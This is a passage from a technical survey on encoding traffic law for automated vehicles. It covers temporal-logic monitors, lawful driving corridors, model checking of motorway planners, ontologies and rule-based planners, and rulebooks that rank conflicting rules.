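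A more serious problem arises because the vehicle constantly replans. A plan to change to the right-hand lane is legal. Once the car is there, a new plan that starts beside the other vehicle and ends in front of it is also legal, because the trace no longer begins with *b*. The car has then overtaken on the right, although every plan passed the check. Esterle and colleagues point out this problem and suggest including past states in the trace. MTL's past operators suit this, provided that the vehicle stores enough of its recent history.

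### Restricting the planner's search to lawful states

A checker can reject a plan but does not supply a better one. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich works out where the vehicle can lawfully be before the planner looks for a trajectory. Its method calculates the reachable set, which contains every position and velocity the vehicle can attain at each time step, and removes the parts that would break a rule. *Computing Specification-Compliant Reachable Sets for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles* (Irani Liu and Althoff) used a simpler logic in which each rule carries time labels, and *Specification-Compliant Driving Corridors for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles* (Irani Liu and Althoff, 2023) extended the method to MTL.

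In the 2023 version, the program splits the reachable set according to which predicates, such as "on the right-hand lane", hold in each part. It then uses model checking to keep only the sequences of parts that satisfy all the formulas. This leaves a set of driving corridors, each of which limits position and velocity at every time step. If no sequence satisfies the rules, no corridor exists, and the vehicle detects the conflict before it starts planning. Choosing which rule to break then requires a rule hierarchy.

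Irani Liu and Althoff tested the corridors with a planner that generates thousands of trajectories and checks them one by one. In their motorway scenario, a car is joining from a slip road, so the automated vehicle must not move into the right-hand lane. All the drivable trajectories complied when the planner sampled them from the corridor, compared with 58% without it. They then also required the vehicle to reach a particular stretch of road between 1.0 and 2.4 seconds after the start. Without the corridor, 18 of 3,839 drivable trajectories (0.5%) complied, compared with 1,021 of 4,031 (25%) with it. When the planner also discarded every trajectory that left the corridor at any point, the remaining 62 all complied.

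In the easier cases, the ordinary planner found its first lawful trajectory sooner, because calculating the corridor takes time. The corridor gives an advantage when lawful options are scarce, which is also when it takes less time to calculate. In a crowded street scene, the calculation took about 140 ms at an initial speed of 4.7 m/s and 58 ms at 13.1 m/s, because a faster car had fewer ways to avoid a collision.

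Lercher and Althoff (2024) made the method faster in *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking* by checking the rules during the calculation instead of afterwards. They translate the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states that records how much of the rule the vehicle has fulfilled. The program immediately discards any part of the reachable set for which the automaton has no permitted transition. In an intersection scenario where the vehicle had to give way to a car on a priority road, the calculation took 12 ms instead of 185 ms.

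They also ran it on 125 recorded motorway scenes with vehicles joining from a slip road. With a planning horizon of 2.4 seconds, it finished within 70 ms in 75% of the scenes and took at most 332 ms. These times are promising, although the laptop used for the tests had no other tasks to run.

The calculated set is deliberately large enough to contain every lawful trajectory of the modelled vehicle, but it also contains some unlawful ones, so the planner still has to check its final choice. The set also depends on predictions of what other road users will do, and the prototype uses only the most likely trajectory for each. If the joining car brakes unexpectedly, a corridor that the program calculated as lawful may not be lawful.

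### Model-checking an industrial planner

Formulas can also expose errors in the planner's code before anyone installs it in a car. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2024), König, Heinzemann and colleagues applied model checking to a motorway behaviour planner that Bosch was developing with Cariad, the Volkswagen Group's software company. They examined the more than 1,000 lines of C++ that decide whether to change to the faster lane, using a model checker from the Italian research institute FBK.

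Their tools automatically translate this code into the model checker's language and connect it to a simplified motorway with three straight lanes. Each second, any of the other cars may change its acceleration to a value between −8 and 6 m/s², and may start or abandon a lane change. The model excludes only behaviour so extreme that the automated vehicle could not avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking immediately. The model checker then searches for any sequence of events that violates a formula, which here requires that the automated vehicle never overlap a car in front of it.

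It found two errors:

- The planner stored only the nearest car ahead in each lane. In one sequence, that car was leaving the lane and accelerating while another car further ahead braked hard. The planner took the road to be clearing, accelerated and caused a collision.
- When changing lanes, the planner considered only cars in the neighbouring lanes. It decided to move to the middle lane, waited two seconds and then moved, while a car from the far lane was merging into the same space.

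In both cases, the planner's representation of the traffic omitted a relevant car. The error was in choosing what to store, so testing whether the code handled the stored cars correctly would not have revealed it. König and colleagues replayed both collisions in a simulator with the complete driving software, which confirmed that the translation had not introduced them. They acknowledge that ordinary testing could have found the same errors, but judge that it would have taken considerably more effort.

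Finding errors is much faster than proving their absence. A search limited to a fixed number of steps usually took about a minute with one or two other cars and about 20 minutes with ten. An unlimited search, which can prove that no collision is possible in the model, averaged 16.6 hours with three other cars. With four, the only completed run took 5.7 days. König and colleagues corrected both errors in a small planner that they published in place of the confidential one, and proved that it caused no such collisions. They say it is unclear what such a proof means for a real car, since the model assumes perfect perception, exact control and one-second time steps. They also consider the method impractical at present for planners based on neural networks.

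### MakSafe and forecasts that branch

*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni et al., 2026) avoids fixed time steps. Its framework represents the road as lane segments and describes each vehicle by sets of these segments, called semantic zones. A collision zone is the stretch of lane the vehicle's body covers at one moment, and a reachability zone is everything the body would sweep over during a given period. The framework calculates this swept area directly from speed and acceleration, so it does not depend on samples as the crossing example above does.

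The forecast branches only where the automated vehicle has a choice. This produces a tree of possible traces, and the program gives each branch its own verdict. In the worked example, the rule requires a time to collision of more than two seconds. The automated vehicle is travelling at 5 m/s and is about to reach a split in its lane. Each branch has a car 5.5 m ahead, measured bumper to bumper. The car on the left also travels at 5 m/s, so the gap stays constant and the branch is safe. The car on the right travels at 2 m/s, so the gap would close in about 1.8 seconds, which breaks the rule. If the automated vehicle slows to 2 m/s, it does not reach the split within two seconds, and the program reports no violation.

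One check took between about 23 and 61 microseconds with 10 to 50 surrounding vehicles. These times do not include exploring a branching tree, because the automated vehicle in the benchmark never came close enough to a split to have a choice. The time needed for that exploration grows exponentially with the number of successive decisions. MakSafe also assumes that every other vehicle keeps its current acceleration. A "safe" verdict therefore covers several choices by the automated vehicle but not a sudden stop by the car ahead, which the safe-distance rule by Maierhofer and colleagues is meant to allow for.

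### Assumptions hidden in predicates

Salem and colleagues describe the motorway rules, and similar work by Rizaldi, Nikol, Westhofen and their co-authors, as a direct translation of the StVO into formal logic. They object that the predicates in such a translation hide the developers' qualitative and numerical assumptions about what the law means.

The motorway rules contain many such decisions. The formula that restricts passing on the right makes an exception for congestion, defined as at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane, each travelling at no more than 10 km/h. In such traffic a car may pass on the right at a "slightly higher speed", which means less than 20 km/h faster. Braking counts as abrupt beyond 2 m/s², and a vehicle impedes traffic if it drives at least 54 km/h below the speed it could use. The wide margin in this last threshold may largely explain why 99.8% of the recorded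 vehicles complied with the rule.

Qualitative assumptions are harder to spot because they do not appear as numbers. The Vienna Convention requires drivers to stop for pedestrians who are using or intend to use a crossing. Esterle and colleagues formalise this as a ban on being on a crossing in front of a pedestrian. Their formula omits intention, which is also the difficult part of the German provision. The Convention also forbids overtaking a vehicle that is slowing down or waiting at a crossing. They acknowledge that their formula instead forbids overtaking any vehicle immediately before a crossing, because their model does not represent slowing down.

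Defenders of direct translation can reasonably reply that Maierhofer and colleagues wrote an intermediate version for lawyers between the statute and the formula, and published their numerical thresholds in a table. Anyone who disagrees with the 20 km/h threshold can change it without altering the formula and run the evaluation again. A more elaborate method does not remove the problem either. In the crossing study by Salem and colleagues, "near" became "in the neighbouring zone" and the car hit a pedestrian. Researchers can also test an assumption by running a formula on recordings of thousands of vehicles, which they cannot do with a legal opinion.

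The objection still holds for the reasons behind the thresholds. The table calls every threshold "user-defined" and gives no sources. The rule on passing on the right cites a legal commentary, but a reader can't tell whether the 20 km/h comes from it or from the engineers. Maierhofer and colleagues also don't report how the compliance figures change with other values. They could easily repair both omissions by attaching a source to each threshold and repeating the evaluation over a range of values. The two approaches are therefore more compatible than the criticism suggests, because the formula can test compliance using thresholds justified in the legal opinion.

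### A correct monitor and a false predicate

A monitor relies on other software for information about the road. In the motorway work, that software evaluates the predicates, and the monitor only combines the results. If the software evaluates a predicate as false when it should be true, the monitor can apply its formula correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

In the first approach in the crossing example, for instance, the car broke the rule at 3 seconds, with a margin of −1. Suppose that the perception software loses the pedestrian at that moment, perhaps because a lamp post hides them, and finds them again a second later. Then *p* is false at 3 seconds, so the rule requires nothing and holds trivially. The smallest margin among the other samples is 0.5, so the monitor reports that the car complied, with the same value as for the car that braked in time.

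Robustness protects against small measurement errors. With a margin of 0.5 in this example, errors below 0.5 m in the sampled distances and 0.5 m/s in the sampled speeds cannot reverse the verdict. But the margin measures how far a quantity is from its threshold, not how likely the pedestrian is to exist. The software may also mistake a pole for a pedestrian. The monitor then reports violations that did not happen, and a planner that uses lawful corridors may brake unnecessarily.

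The published results give little evidence of how often this would happen, because they leave out perception. Esterle and colleagues assume that the vehicle can observe everything, König and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of the surroundings, and the drone recordings show the traffic from above. Manas and colleagues consider the reliability of perception one of the main difficulties for legal compliance. One possible remedy they describe infers from the rest of the scene which objects the sensors have probably missed. Its first prediction was correct in about 87% of cases on recorded driving data, which makes it useful as a warning but too unreliable for deciding whether a pedestrian is there.

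Engineers can partly fix this within the logic by replacing *p* with O<sub>[0,1]</sub> *p*, so that the rule applies whenever the software has detected a pedestrian within the last second. In the example, the monitor then finds the violation at 3 seconds despite the gap in detection, but the rule also holds the car for up to a second after the pedestrian has left. The change does not help if the software never detected the pedestrian.

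## Rules and maps that the vehicle queries while driving

The monitors and driving corridors described above apply a fixed set of formulas. Engineers can instead install a knowledge base in the vehicle, so that the driving software can look up who has priority or what a lane marking means. One part holds general knowledge, for example that a vehicle about to reach a stop sign has to stop. The other part lists the individual things currently around the vehicle. Developers filled in this second part by hand in the crossing study by Salem and colleagues, but on the road the perception software has to do it several times a second.

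### From detected objects to a manoeuvre

In *Ontology-Based Context Awareness for Driving Assistance Systems*, Armand, Filliat and Ibañez-Guzman (2014) ran this cycle in a test car on closed roads. The GPS receiver delivered a new position twice a second, and each time the software updated its entries for the vehicle ahead, for pedestrians, and for the crossings and stop signs stored in a map. Each entry had a type and a distance from the car. A reasoner then applied 14 SWRL rules.

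Some of these rules turn distances into relations. On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, a vehicle counts as following another if it is within 42 m of it, which is three seconds' travel at the limit. It counts as about to reach a stop sign if it is within 70 m, or five seconds' travel. A pedestrian within 3 m of a crossing counts as close to it. Other rules, based on French traffic law, derive duties from these relations.

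One car's duty to stop can create the same duty for the car behind it. In a worked example, three cars approach a stop sign. The front car is 20 m from the sign and has to stop. The middle car is 35 m behind the front car, so it counts as following and has to stop too. The rear car is 85 m from the sign, too far away for the stop-sign rule to apply, but it is 30 m behind the middle car and therefore has to stop behind it.

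As in the rules by Salem and colleagues, a pedestrian's position serves as a proxy for intention, but the required response is milder. A car must slow down for a pedestrian beside the crossing but must stop only for one on the road. This is closer to the German legal opinion than Salem and colleagues' rule was.

Armand and colleagues designed their output for a system that checks whether a human driver has noticed the relevant road users. In *Core Ontologies for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Ichise and colleagues sent theirs to a path planner. Their knowledge base contained a map of part of Nagoya with 111 intersections, and a 4.4 km route divided into 140 segments. The software queried the knowledge base for the current speed limit and the next lane. When the sensors detected another vehicle, the software added that vehicle's speed, position and heading, and a reasoner applied right-of-way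 rules for narrow roads and for intersections without traffic lights. The planner received a decision such as "Stop", "Go" or "Give Way" and changed the route or stopped the car.

Engineers can replace the rules because they are separate from the planner's code. In *Ontology-based traffic scene modeling, traffic regulations dependent situational awareness and decision-making*, Buechel, Hinz and colleagues (2017) built a modular ontology so that a vehicle could switch from one country's traffic regulations to another's. They evaluated it on scenarios that included police officers directing traffic and street railways crossing the road.

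### Reasoning times

Reasoning time depends heavily on the question. In *A Concept to Support AI Models by Using Ontologies*, Grabowski and Wang translated the German technical specification for lane markings into an ontology and merged it with a general traffic vocabulary from the standards association ASAM. Finding where a stop line may occur took less than 100 ms, but inferring from the neighbouring lanes whether a broken line bordered a cycle lane took more than 10 seconds.

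| | Knowledge base | Query | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armand and colleagues | 14 rules; two vehicles, a pedestrian, a crossing and a stop sign | what the driver must be aware of | 71 ms on average |
| Zhao and colleagues | 36,424 statements, including the map | whether to go, stop or give way | about 150 ms on average |
| Grabowski and Wang | more than 2,000 axioms | where a stop line may occur | under 100 ms |
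| Grabowski and Wang | the same | what kind of line borders the lane | over 10 s |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1 m in 71 ms, 2 m in 150 ms and 139 m in 10 seconds. The first two delays are tolerable for deciding who goes first at an intersection, but 10 seconds is too long. Grabowski and Wang attribute the 10-second delay to the number of axioms and to their hardware, and suggest removing the parts of the vocabulary that a query does not need. But their quick answer came from the same ontology, so the kind of inference evidently matters as well as the ontology's size.

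Engineers can also let the reasoner run separately from the sensor updates. Hülsen, Zöllner and Weiss (2011), in *Traffic intersection situation description ontology for advanced driver assistance*, described complex intersections with many lanes, signs and vehicles, and inferred which traffic rules applied. A companion paper, *Asynchronous real-time framework for knowledge-based intersection assistance* (2011), tested the approach in simulation. The simulated sensor data changed in very short cycles, while the knowledge base was updated separately and answered queries once the reasoner had finished. The answers therefore describe a slightly earlier scene. This delay does little harm when the query is about which road has priority, but an answer may miss a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb.

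Another option is to do the reasoning before the trip. In *Construction and evaluation of a decision-making system for autonomous cars*, Miyazaki, Mii and colleagues automatically converted ontologies and rules into a decision table that gives the same results about 40 times faster, but engineers have to regenerate the table whenever they change a rule.

### A planner made of rules

In *Expert System and a Rule Set Development Method for Urban Behaviour Planning*, Bouchard (2020) used an expert system, a program that applies stored if-then rules to facts, as the behaviour planner of a test car at the University of Waterloo. The software first reduces the scene to discrete attributes, such as "approaching an intersection". It then uses one set of rules to generate possible manoeuvres, each with constraints, and a second set to reconcile the constraints. For example, if the speed limit is 50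 km/h and there is a crosswalk ahead, one rule may give a speed of 50 km/h and another 30 km/h, and the second set selects the lower speed. If the rules produce different manoeuvres, the planner takes the one that ranks highest in a fixed order, which runs from holding the set speed to an emergency stop.

The car drove with 75 rules, of which just over half triggered an emergency stop. Thirty of these emergency-stop rules reacted to faulty data from other parts of the software, and the rest marked the limits of the operational design domain. The car could therefore check these limits, which developers often record only in a document.

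The planner was fast enough for use in the car. It could answer up to 300 queries a second, while the car's other components averaged about 10 cycles a second, and it re-evaluated a rule only when one of the rule's facts had changed. Its rules operate on a prepared list of simple facts, which is much easier than drawing inferences from a large ontology.

Bouchard also wrote 685 tests, each describing part of a scene and the manoeuvre expected there. These tests are closer to a behaviour specification than the rules are, because they specify what the car should do and the rules implement it. When the car misbehaves, an engineer can trace the decision back to the conditions that caused it and add a test. An algorithm then adjusts the rules until they pass every test. In Bouchard's worked example, it finds two repairs that pass. One has fewer conditions and runs faster, while the other has an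 extra condition that keeps it from overlapping with another rule. The car would behave differently under each repair in some scenes that no test covers.

On public roads, the safety driver intervened 58 times in 110 km, or about once every 1.9 km. The thesis attributes none of these interventions to planning errors. Its abstract attributes them to noisy perception and the short range of the lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. The evaluation chapter also lists situations outside the operational design domain and deadlocks at intersections, which were caused by noisy perception combined with cautious rules. The deadlocks are also planning failures, because perception will always be somewhat noisy and a rule set that leaves the car waiting indefinitely lacks a rule for that case, such as Autoware's timeout for pedestrians who stand still.

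### Highway Code rules that people and vehicles can read

Bouchard's rules are readable to engineers, but Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, want drivers, lawyers and vehicles to use the same text. They rewrote the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can translate into Prolog, a logic programming language. Irvine and colleagues' structured English serves a similar purpose at design time, but a vehicle can query the Prolog version of the rules while driving.

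Rule 171 of the Code requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap. Sartor and colleagues divide this into two steps. A vehicle approaching the sign must stop, and once there, it queries the rules for permission to enter the junction. The program can translate the answer and the steps that led to it back into English, so after an accident, investigators could read why the program gave the vehicle permission to go.

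The test environment is a simulation with three roads and two intersections. Separate code prevents vehicles from occupying the same space, so they can drive without the legal rules. Vehicles can therefore break these rules, as human drivers can. Monitoring programs record potential violations, and other programs then determine whether a violation is punishable or falls under an exception.

The shared text works best for rules with the word "MUST", which have a direct basis in legislation. Much of the Code consists of advice such as taking extra care, and Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle may need additional rules to interpret it. Even in rule 171, somebody has to define a safe gap in seconds or metres. Unless that definition is published with the rule, a human reader and a vehicle may interpret the same sentence differently. The simulation assumes that all sensor readings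 are correct.

### When no pedestrian is detected

When a vehicle approaches a crossing and its knowledge base contains no pedestrian, the kind of logic it uses determines whether it may conclude that nobody is there.

Under closed-world reasoning, a program treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. Prolog's standard negation works this way, as do most databases. If no pedestrian is recorded, the program concludes that there is none, and a rule such as "if there is no pedestrian, drive on" applies. OWL uses open-world reasoning, in which a missing statement is unknown. The reasoner then cannot conclude from a missing record that the crossing is empty, so the rule never applies and the car might wait forever.

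Open-world reasoning is useful when a vehicle sees only part of its surroundings. In *Scene Understanding of Urban Road Intersections with Description Logic*, Hummel, Thiemann and Lulcheva (2008) used it to work out which lane a car was in when the positioning system could not. The camera had detected a kerb, an arrow pointing straight ahead, and a type of line that borders cycle lanes. The knowledge base contained two rules: such arrows occur only in car lanes, and two cycle lanes are never adjacent. The car therefore had to be in a car lane with a cycle lane to its right, and only one lane on the map fitted that description.

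Hummel and colleagues added statements that the intersection had no more roads, lanes or junctions than the map listed. This closes the world for these things and leaves it open for everything else. Engineers could treat pedestrians similarly, by letting the vehicle conclude that an area has no pedestrians only if its sensors have a clear view of it and would reliably detect a person there. Whether anyone is on a pavement hidden behind a parked van would remain unknown, and a separate rule could require the car to slow down near it.

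Bouchard's planner has a third value, null, for this purpose. But null can mean either that a fact is unknown, such as the heading of a newly detected object, or that it does not apply, such as the width of the next intersection when there isn't one. Only an unknown fact calls for caution, so a rule that reacts to null may need further facts to distinguish the two.

Even with an open-world logic, a vehicle's caution depends in practice on what the planner does when a query returns no answer. The crossing study used OWL, which is an open-world logic, but in scenario B the car drove on, apparently by default.

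### From facts to probabilities

A specification treats a pedestrian's presence at the crossing as a fact, whereas a detector on the road gives it a probability of, say, 0.7. Hummel and colleagues listed the use of probabilities among the open challenges for description logic, the family of logics on which OWL is based.

The simplest solution is a threshold above which the software treats a detection as a fact. For example, the crossing rules by Salem and colleagues require zebra markings, a blue sign and a nearby pedestrian. If the vehicle detects these with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6, all three become facts and the vehicle has to stop. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three detections are correct is only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5, but the reasoner has no record of this.

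The opposite error, missing a real sign, is more dangerous. If a branch partly hides the sign and its probability falls to 0.55, the sign disappears from the knowledge base. The reasoner can then no longer infer a valid crossing or the duty to stop, even if the vehicle detects the pedestrian with 99% confidence. If the sign's probability fluctuates around the threshold, the duty repeatedly appears and disappears. Bouchard observed this kind of instability on the road, where noisy perception made attributes switch back and forth and the planner could not choose a consistent sequence of manoeuvres.

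Inference can also conceal weak evidence. In one example by Grabowski and Wang, the vehicle detects a lane marking with low confidence and a cycle lane beyond it with high confidence, so the reasoner infers that the marking is a cycle-lane line. Another of their rules infers a cycle lane from such a marking. If the vehicle was wrong about the cycle lane, the inferred marking could later look like independent evidence for it. Software can prevent this by recording which facts were observed and which were inferred.

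A planner can instead keep the probabilities and weigh the possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that a pedestrian intends to cross, *H* the cost of failing to yield and *S* the cost of an unnecessary stop. Driving on has an expected cost of *pH*, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*S*. Stopping is therefore better if

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *H*).

If failing to yield is nine times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the vehicle should stop whenever *p* exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and the vehicle may stop for almost anyone standing near a crossing.

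Section 26 of the StVO specifies neither cost, yet the software now implements a decision about how often the vehicle may wrongly fail to yield. Using a fixed threshold of 0.6 also implements such a decision, but less explicitly. Choosing either number means interpreting the law, so the choice needs a recorded reason as much as the thresholds in the motorway rules do.

### Behavioural requirements stored in the map

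Engineers can work out some conclusions in advance because they do not depend on who is on the road. The Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description, which Felix Glatzki, Moritz Lippert and Hermann Winner developed at the Technical University of Darmstadt, stores these conclusions in the map. Lippert and Winner's *Capability-Based Routes for Development, Testing and Operation of Safe Automated Vehicles* explains the format and uses it to plan routes.

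The map divides the road into behaviour spaces, which are usually segments of a lane within which the legal demands stay the same. Each space applies to one direction of travel and has four attributes:

- speed, for any limit on how fast the vehicle may travel;
- boundary, for the conditions on entering the space or leaving it sideways;
- reservation, for who has priority in the space;
- overtake, for whether overtaking is allowed.

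One of their examples is a right turn at a T-junction with a stop sign in Darmstadt. The speed limit is 30 km/h, and overtaking is allowed. The vehicle must stop before entering the behaviour space and must not leave it sideways. The space is reserved for motor vehicles and cyclists from two other behaviour spaces, so the vehicle must give them priority before entering.

Someone has already inferred these demands from the sign, so the vehicle does not have to. The map specifies which road users matter and where they would come from, but the vehicle still has to perceive whether a cyclist is coming.

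Engineers get the full set of requirements only when they join the spaces into a route, because some duties arise from the transition between two spaces. At the T-junction, for instance, the vehicle must also adjust its speed early enough to show the others that it will give way. The map does not include requirements that apply everywhere, such as avoiding collisions.

### Routes within the vehicle's capabilities

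Lippert and Winner then compare each space on a route with what tests have shown the vehicle can do. For a duty to give way, they consider the types of road user, the speed limits, the widths of the roads, and the position and angle from which traffic approaches. If the tests cover all of these, the space adds no extra cost to the route. Otherwise, the space has infinite cost and the route planner avoids it. The same intersection can therefore be open to a vehicle turning right and closed to one turning left, which a general description of the operational design domain would not show.

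They applied this to a map of large parts of central Darmstadt, with invented sets of capabilities, and requested the shortest route between the same two points each time:

| Proven ability to give way | Effect on the route |
|---|---|
| None | Only places where the vehicle has priority, including a left turn protected by a green arrow |
| To traffic from the right at 80–100°, in 30 km/h zones | A shortcut through a residential area |
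| Also from the right at 50–70° | A left turn that avoids a detour near the end |
| Also to oncoming traffic, in 30 km/h zones | Left turns across oncoming traffic |
| Also to oncoming trams and other traffic, at up to 50 km/h | The shortest route overall |

Each addition shortened the route. The results show that the method reacts sensibly to different capabilities, but they don't show that a real car could drive the routes. Lippert and Winner modelled only the duty to give way, left out pedestrians and hidden areas, and checked only selected intersections. They also assume that proof for one situation covers easier ones, such as a narrower road, and say that tests still have to confirm this.

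The comparison is rigid in places. A road that joins at 75° falls between the two proven ranges, so the planner would exclude it although the vehicle can handle 70° and 80°. The types of road user also have to match exactly. If this rule is taken literally, a vehicle proven to give way to cars, cyclists and trams would not qualify for an otherwise identical junction without trams. Both errors make the planner too cautious. An outdated map is more serious, because roadworks or a new sign can change the demands without changing the stored attributes. Lippert and Winner name keeping the map current as one of the main obstacles to using the method.

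### Official specifications as a source

Somebody also has to put the rules in a form that a program can use. Grabowski and Wang formalised a lane-marking specification that the German Road and Transportation Research Association publishes for road builders, and which road-building authorities have to follow. Its tables list the name, shape and meaning of each marking. They found these tables easy to turn into classes and relations, but had to do it by hand.

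Technical specifications for road markings are a better starting point than the traffic code because they leave less to interpretation. A broken line with 1 m dashes and 2 m gaps marks a cycle lane, while one with 3 m dashes and 6 m gaps is an ordinary urban guiding line. Both have the same dash-to-gap ratio, so a vehicle must measure the lengths or look at the neighbouring lanes to tell them apart.

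The specification applies only in Germany, so Grabowski and Wang recommend a common core vocabulary with a separate module for each country, much like the exchangeable regulations of Buechel and colleagues. The specification dates from 1980 and was last revised in 1993. A newer document replaced its section on motorways in 2019, and replacements for urban and rural roads were still in preparation when Grabowski and Wang wrote. Some streets are older than the specification and do not follow it, so a vehicle that correctly applies the official meaning of a marking can still misread the road.

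## Ranking rules that conflict

A vehicle that reads every marking correctly may still be unable to obey all the rules. It has three options behind the broken-down van on the road with a solid centre line. Crossing the line breaks the rule on solid lines, squeezing past within the lane leaves too little clearance, and staying put blocks the road. A list of rules doesn't specify which one the vehicle should break.

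In the method by Salem and colleagues, developers resolve such conflicts at design time, one scenario at a time. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) argues that listing every combination of conflicting requirements is often intractable, so planners typically have to resolve conflicts while driving. To do this, they need a rule hierarchy, which is a general ranking of the rules.

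### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the formalism that the self-driving company nuTonomy used for its cars. A rule is a function *r* that gives each possible outcome *x* a violation score *r*(*x*) ≥ 0, where zero means full compliance. A rulebook is a finite set of these rules with a pre-order, a ranking in which one rule can outrank another, two rules can share a rank, or two rules can be left unranked relative to each other.

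The scores measure how badly a rule is broken because no outcome is ruled out in advance, and the vehicle must take the least bad option even when every option is bad. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a vehicle that can't avoid an impact at least slows down.

Outcome *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y*, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. When the rules are ranked in a single order without ties, outcomes are compared the way words are alphabetized, on the top rule first and on the next one only if their scores on the top rule are equal.

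Here is a version of their blocked-lane example with illustrative figures, assuming no oncoming traffic:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the van | Distance over the line | Missing clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 0 m | 0 m |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0 m | 0.6 m |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.9 m | 0 m |

Suppose the rule against being blocked outranks the other two, which are not ranked against each other. Squeezing past is worse than staying behind on clearance but better on the higher-ranked rule, so it is better overall. Crossing the line is better than staying behind for the same reason. But squeezing past and crossing the line are incomparable, because each is worse than the other on one lower-ranked rule and both score the same on the higher-ranked one.

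Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as useful, since they leave manufacturers free to settle details. A planner has to choose, however, so developers add priorities until the ranking is complete:

| Ranking, highest first | Choice |
|---|---|
| blocked, clearance, line | cross the line |
| blocked, line, clearance | squeeze past |
| line, clearance, blocked | stay behind |

The first two rankings differ only in the order of clearance and line. Censi and colleagues tried a similar swap in the planner of their research car, and the planned path past a stationary vehicle moved from inside the lane to across its boundary. Any of the three trajectories can be best, depending on the ranking, so the formalism doesn't answer the legal question. It does make the chosen ranking explicit, so a lawyer can find it and dispute it.

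In another of their tests, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority, it stayed in its lane. The second ranking reduces the manufacturer's liability but makes the impact harder. This supports Censi and colleagues' view that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set by regulation after public debate, not by engineers.

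nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They proved that developers can fill a gap in the ranking, merge rules of equal rank or add a rule at the very bottom without reversing any existing strict preference between outcomes. A new traffic law will seldom belong at the bottom, though, and inserting it higher up can change decisions that developers have already checked.

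### From a hierarchy to a single reward

Many planners search for the trajectory with the highest value of a single number. A hierarchy of *N* rules doesn't fit this directly, and in the worst case a planner would have to solve 2<sup>*N*</sup> optimisation problems, one for each combination of rules that it might satisfy. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, convert the hierarchy into one reward. They number the rules from the most important down and calculate each rule's robustness margin *ρ*<sub>*i*</sub>, scaled to lie between −*a*/2 and *a*/2. The reward is

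*R* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [*a*<sup>*N*−*i*+1</sup> step(*ρ*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *ρ*<sub>*i*</sub>/*N*], with *a* > 2,

where step is 1 if the trajectory meets the rule and 0 if it doesn't.

With three rules and *a* = 2.01, the value they use, the bonuses for meeting the rules are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. A trajectory that meets only the first rule scores 8.12, while one that meets only the other two scores 6.05. The second term, the average margin, can change this gap of 2.07 by at most 2.01. A trajectory that meets the first rule therefore always scores higher than one that breaks it, and the average margin affects the ranking only among trajectories that meet the same rules.

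The planner picks the best of 7,776 coarse trajectories and then refines it with a smoothed version of the reward. Each cycle took roughly 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer when the planner had perfect knowledge of how other vehicles would move. *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of reward in the rule-based half of its combined planner.

Veer and colleagues ranked avoiding collisions first, then not crossing solid lines, not crossing dashed lines, staying aligned with the lane, keeping above a minimum speed and keeping below a maximum speed. When a stationary car blocked its lane, the automated vehicle stopped if it was moving slowly enough. If it had too little room to stop, it crossed a dashed line when the next lane had a gap, and otherwise crossed a solid line onto the shoulder. The planner needed no retuning between these cases, which is an advantage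 over hand-adjusted weights. But taken literally, this ranking would keep the vehicle behind a broken-down van indefinitely, even where the law allows it to cross a dashed line, because both line rules outrank the minimum speed.

The reward also differs from Censi and colleagues' rulebook in that it ranks trajectories by whether they meet a rule and uses the size of a violation only to break ties. When a collision is unavoidable, it therefore ranks a hard crash that keeps to its side of the solid line above a gentle crash that crosses it. A rulebook that scores impact energy would rank the gentle crash higher. Engineers could reduce the problem by splitting the collision rule into several, with "no impact above 30 km/h" ranked above "no impact".

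Smoothing also weakens the guarantee. At the steepness Veer and colleagues use to illustrate the reward, a trajectory that meets the top rule by a margin of only 0.01 receives 57% of that rule's bonus, or about 4.7. A trajectory that clearly breaks the top rule but clearly meets the other two would score higher than that.

### Strict priority and weighted costs

Under strict priority, no gain on a lower rule can make up for violating a higher one. An ordinary weighted cost adds the violations together, so it allows this trade when the gain is large enough. Suppose a planner squares each violation and gives line crossing a weight of 100 and hard braking a weight of 1. Crossing the line by 0.1 m adds a penalty of 100 × 0.1² = 1, and braking 2 m/s² beyond the comfort limit adds 2² = 4, so the planner crosses the line. If engineers raise the line-crossing weight to 1,000, the penalty for the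 same crossing is 10 and the planner brakes, but it would still cross by 0.05 m, where the penalty is 2.5. Veer and colleagues' unsmoothed reward avoids this because each rule's bonus is fixed, no matter how large the violations of other rules are.

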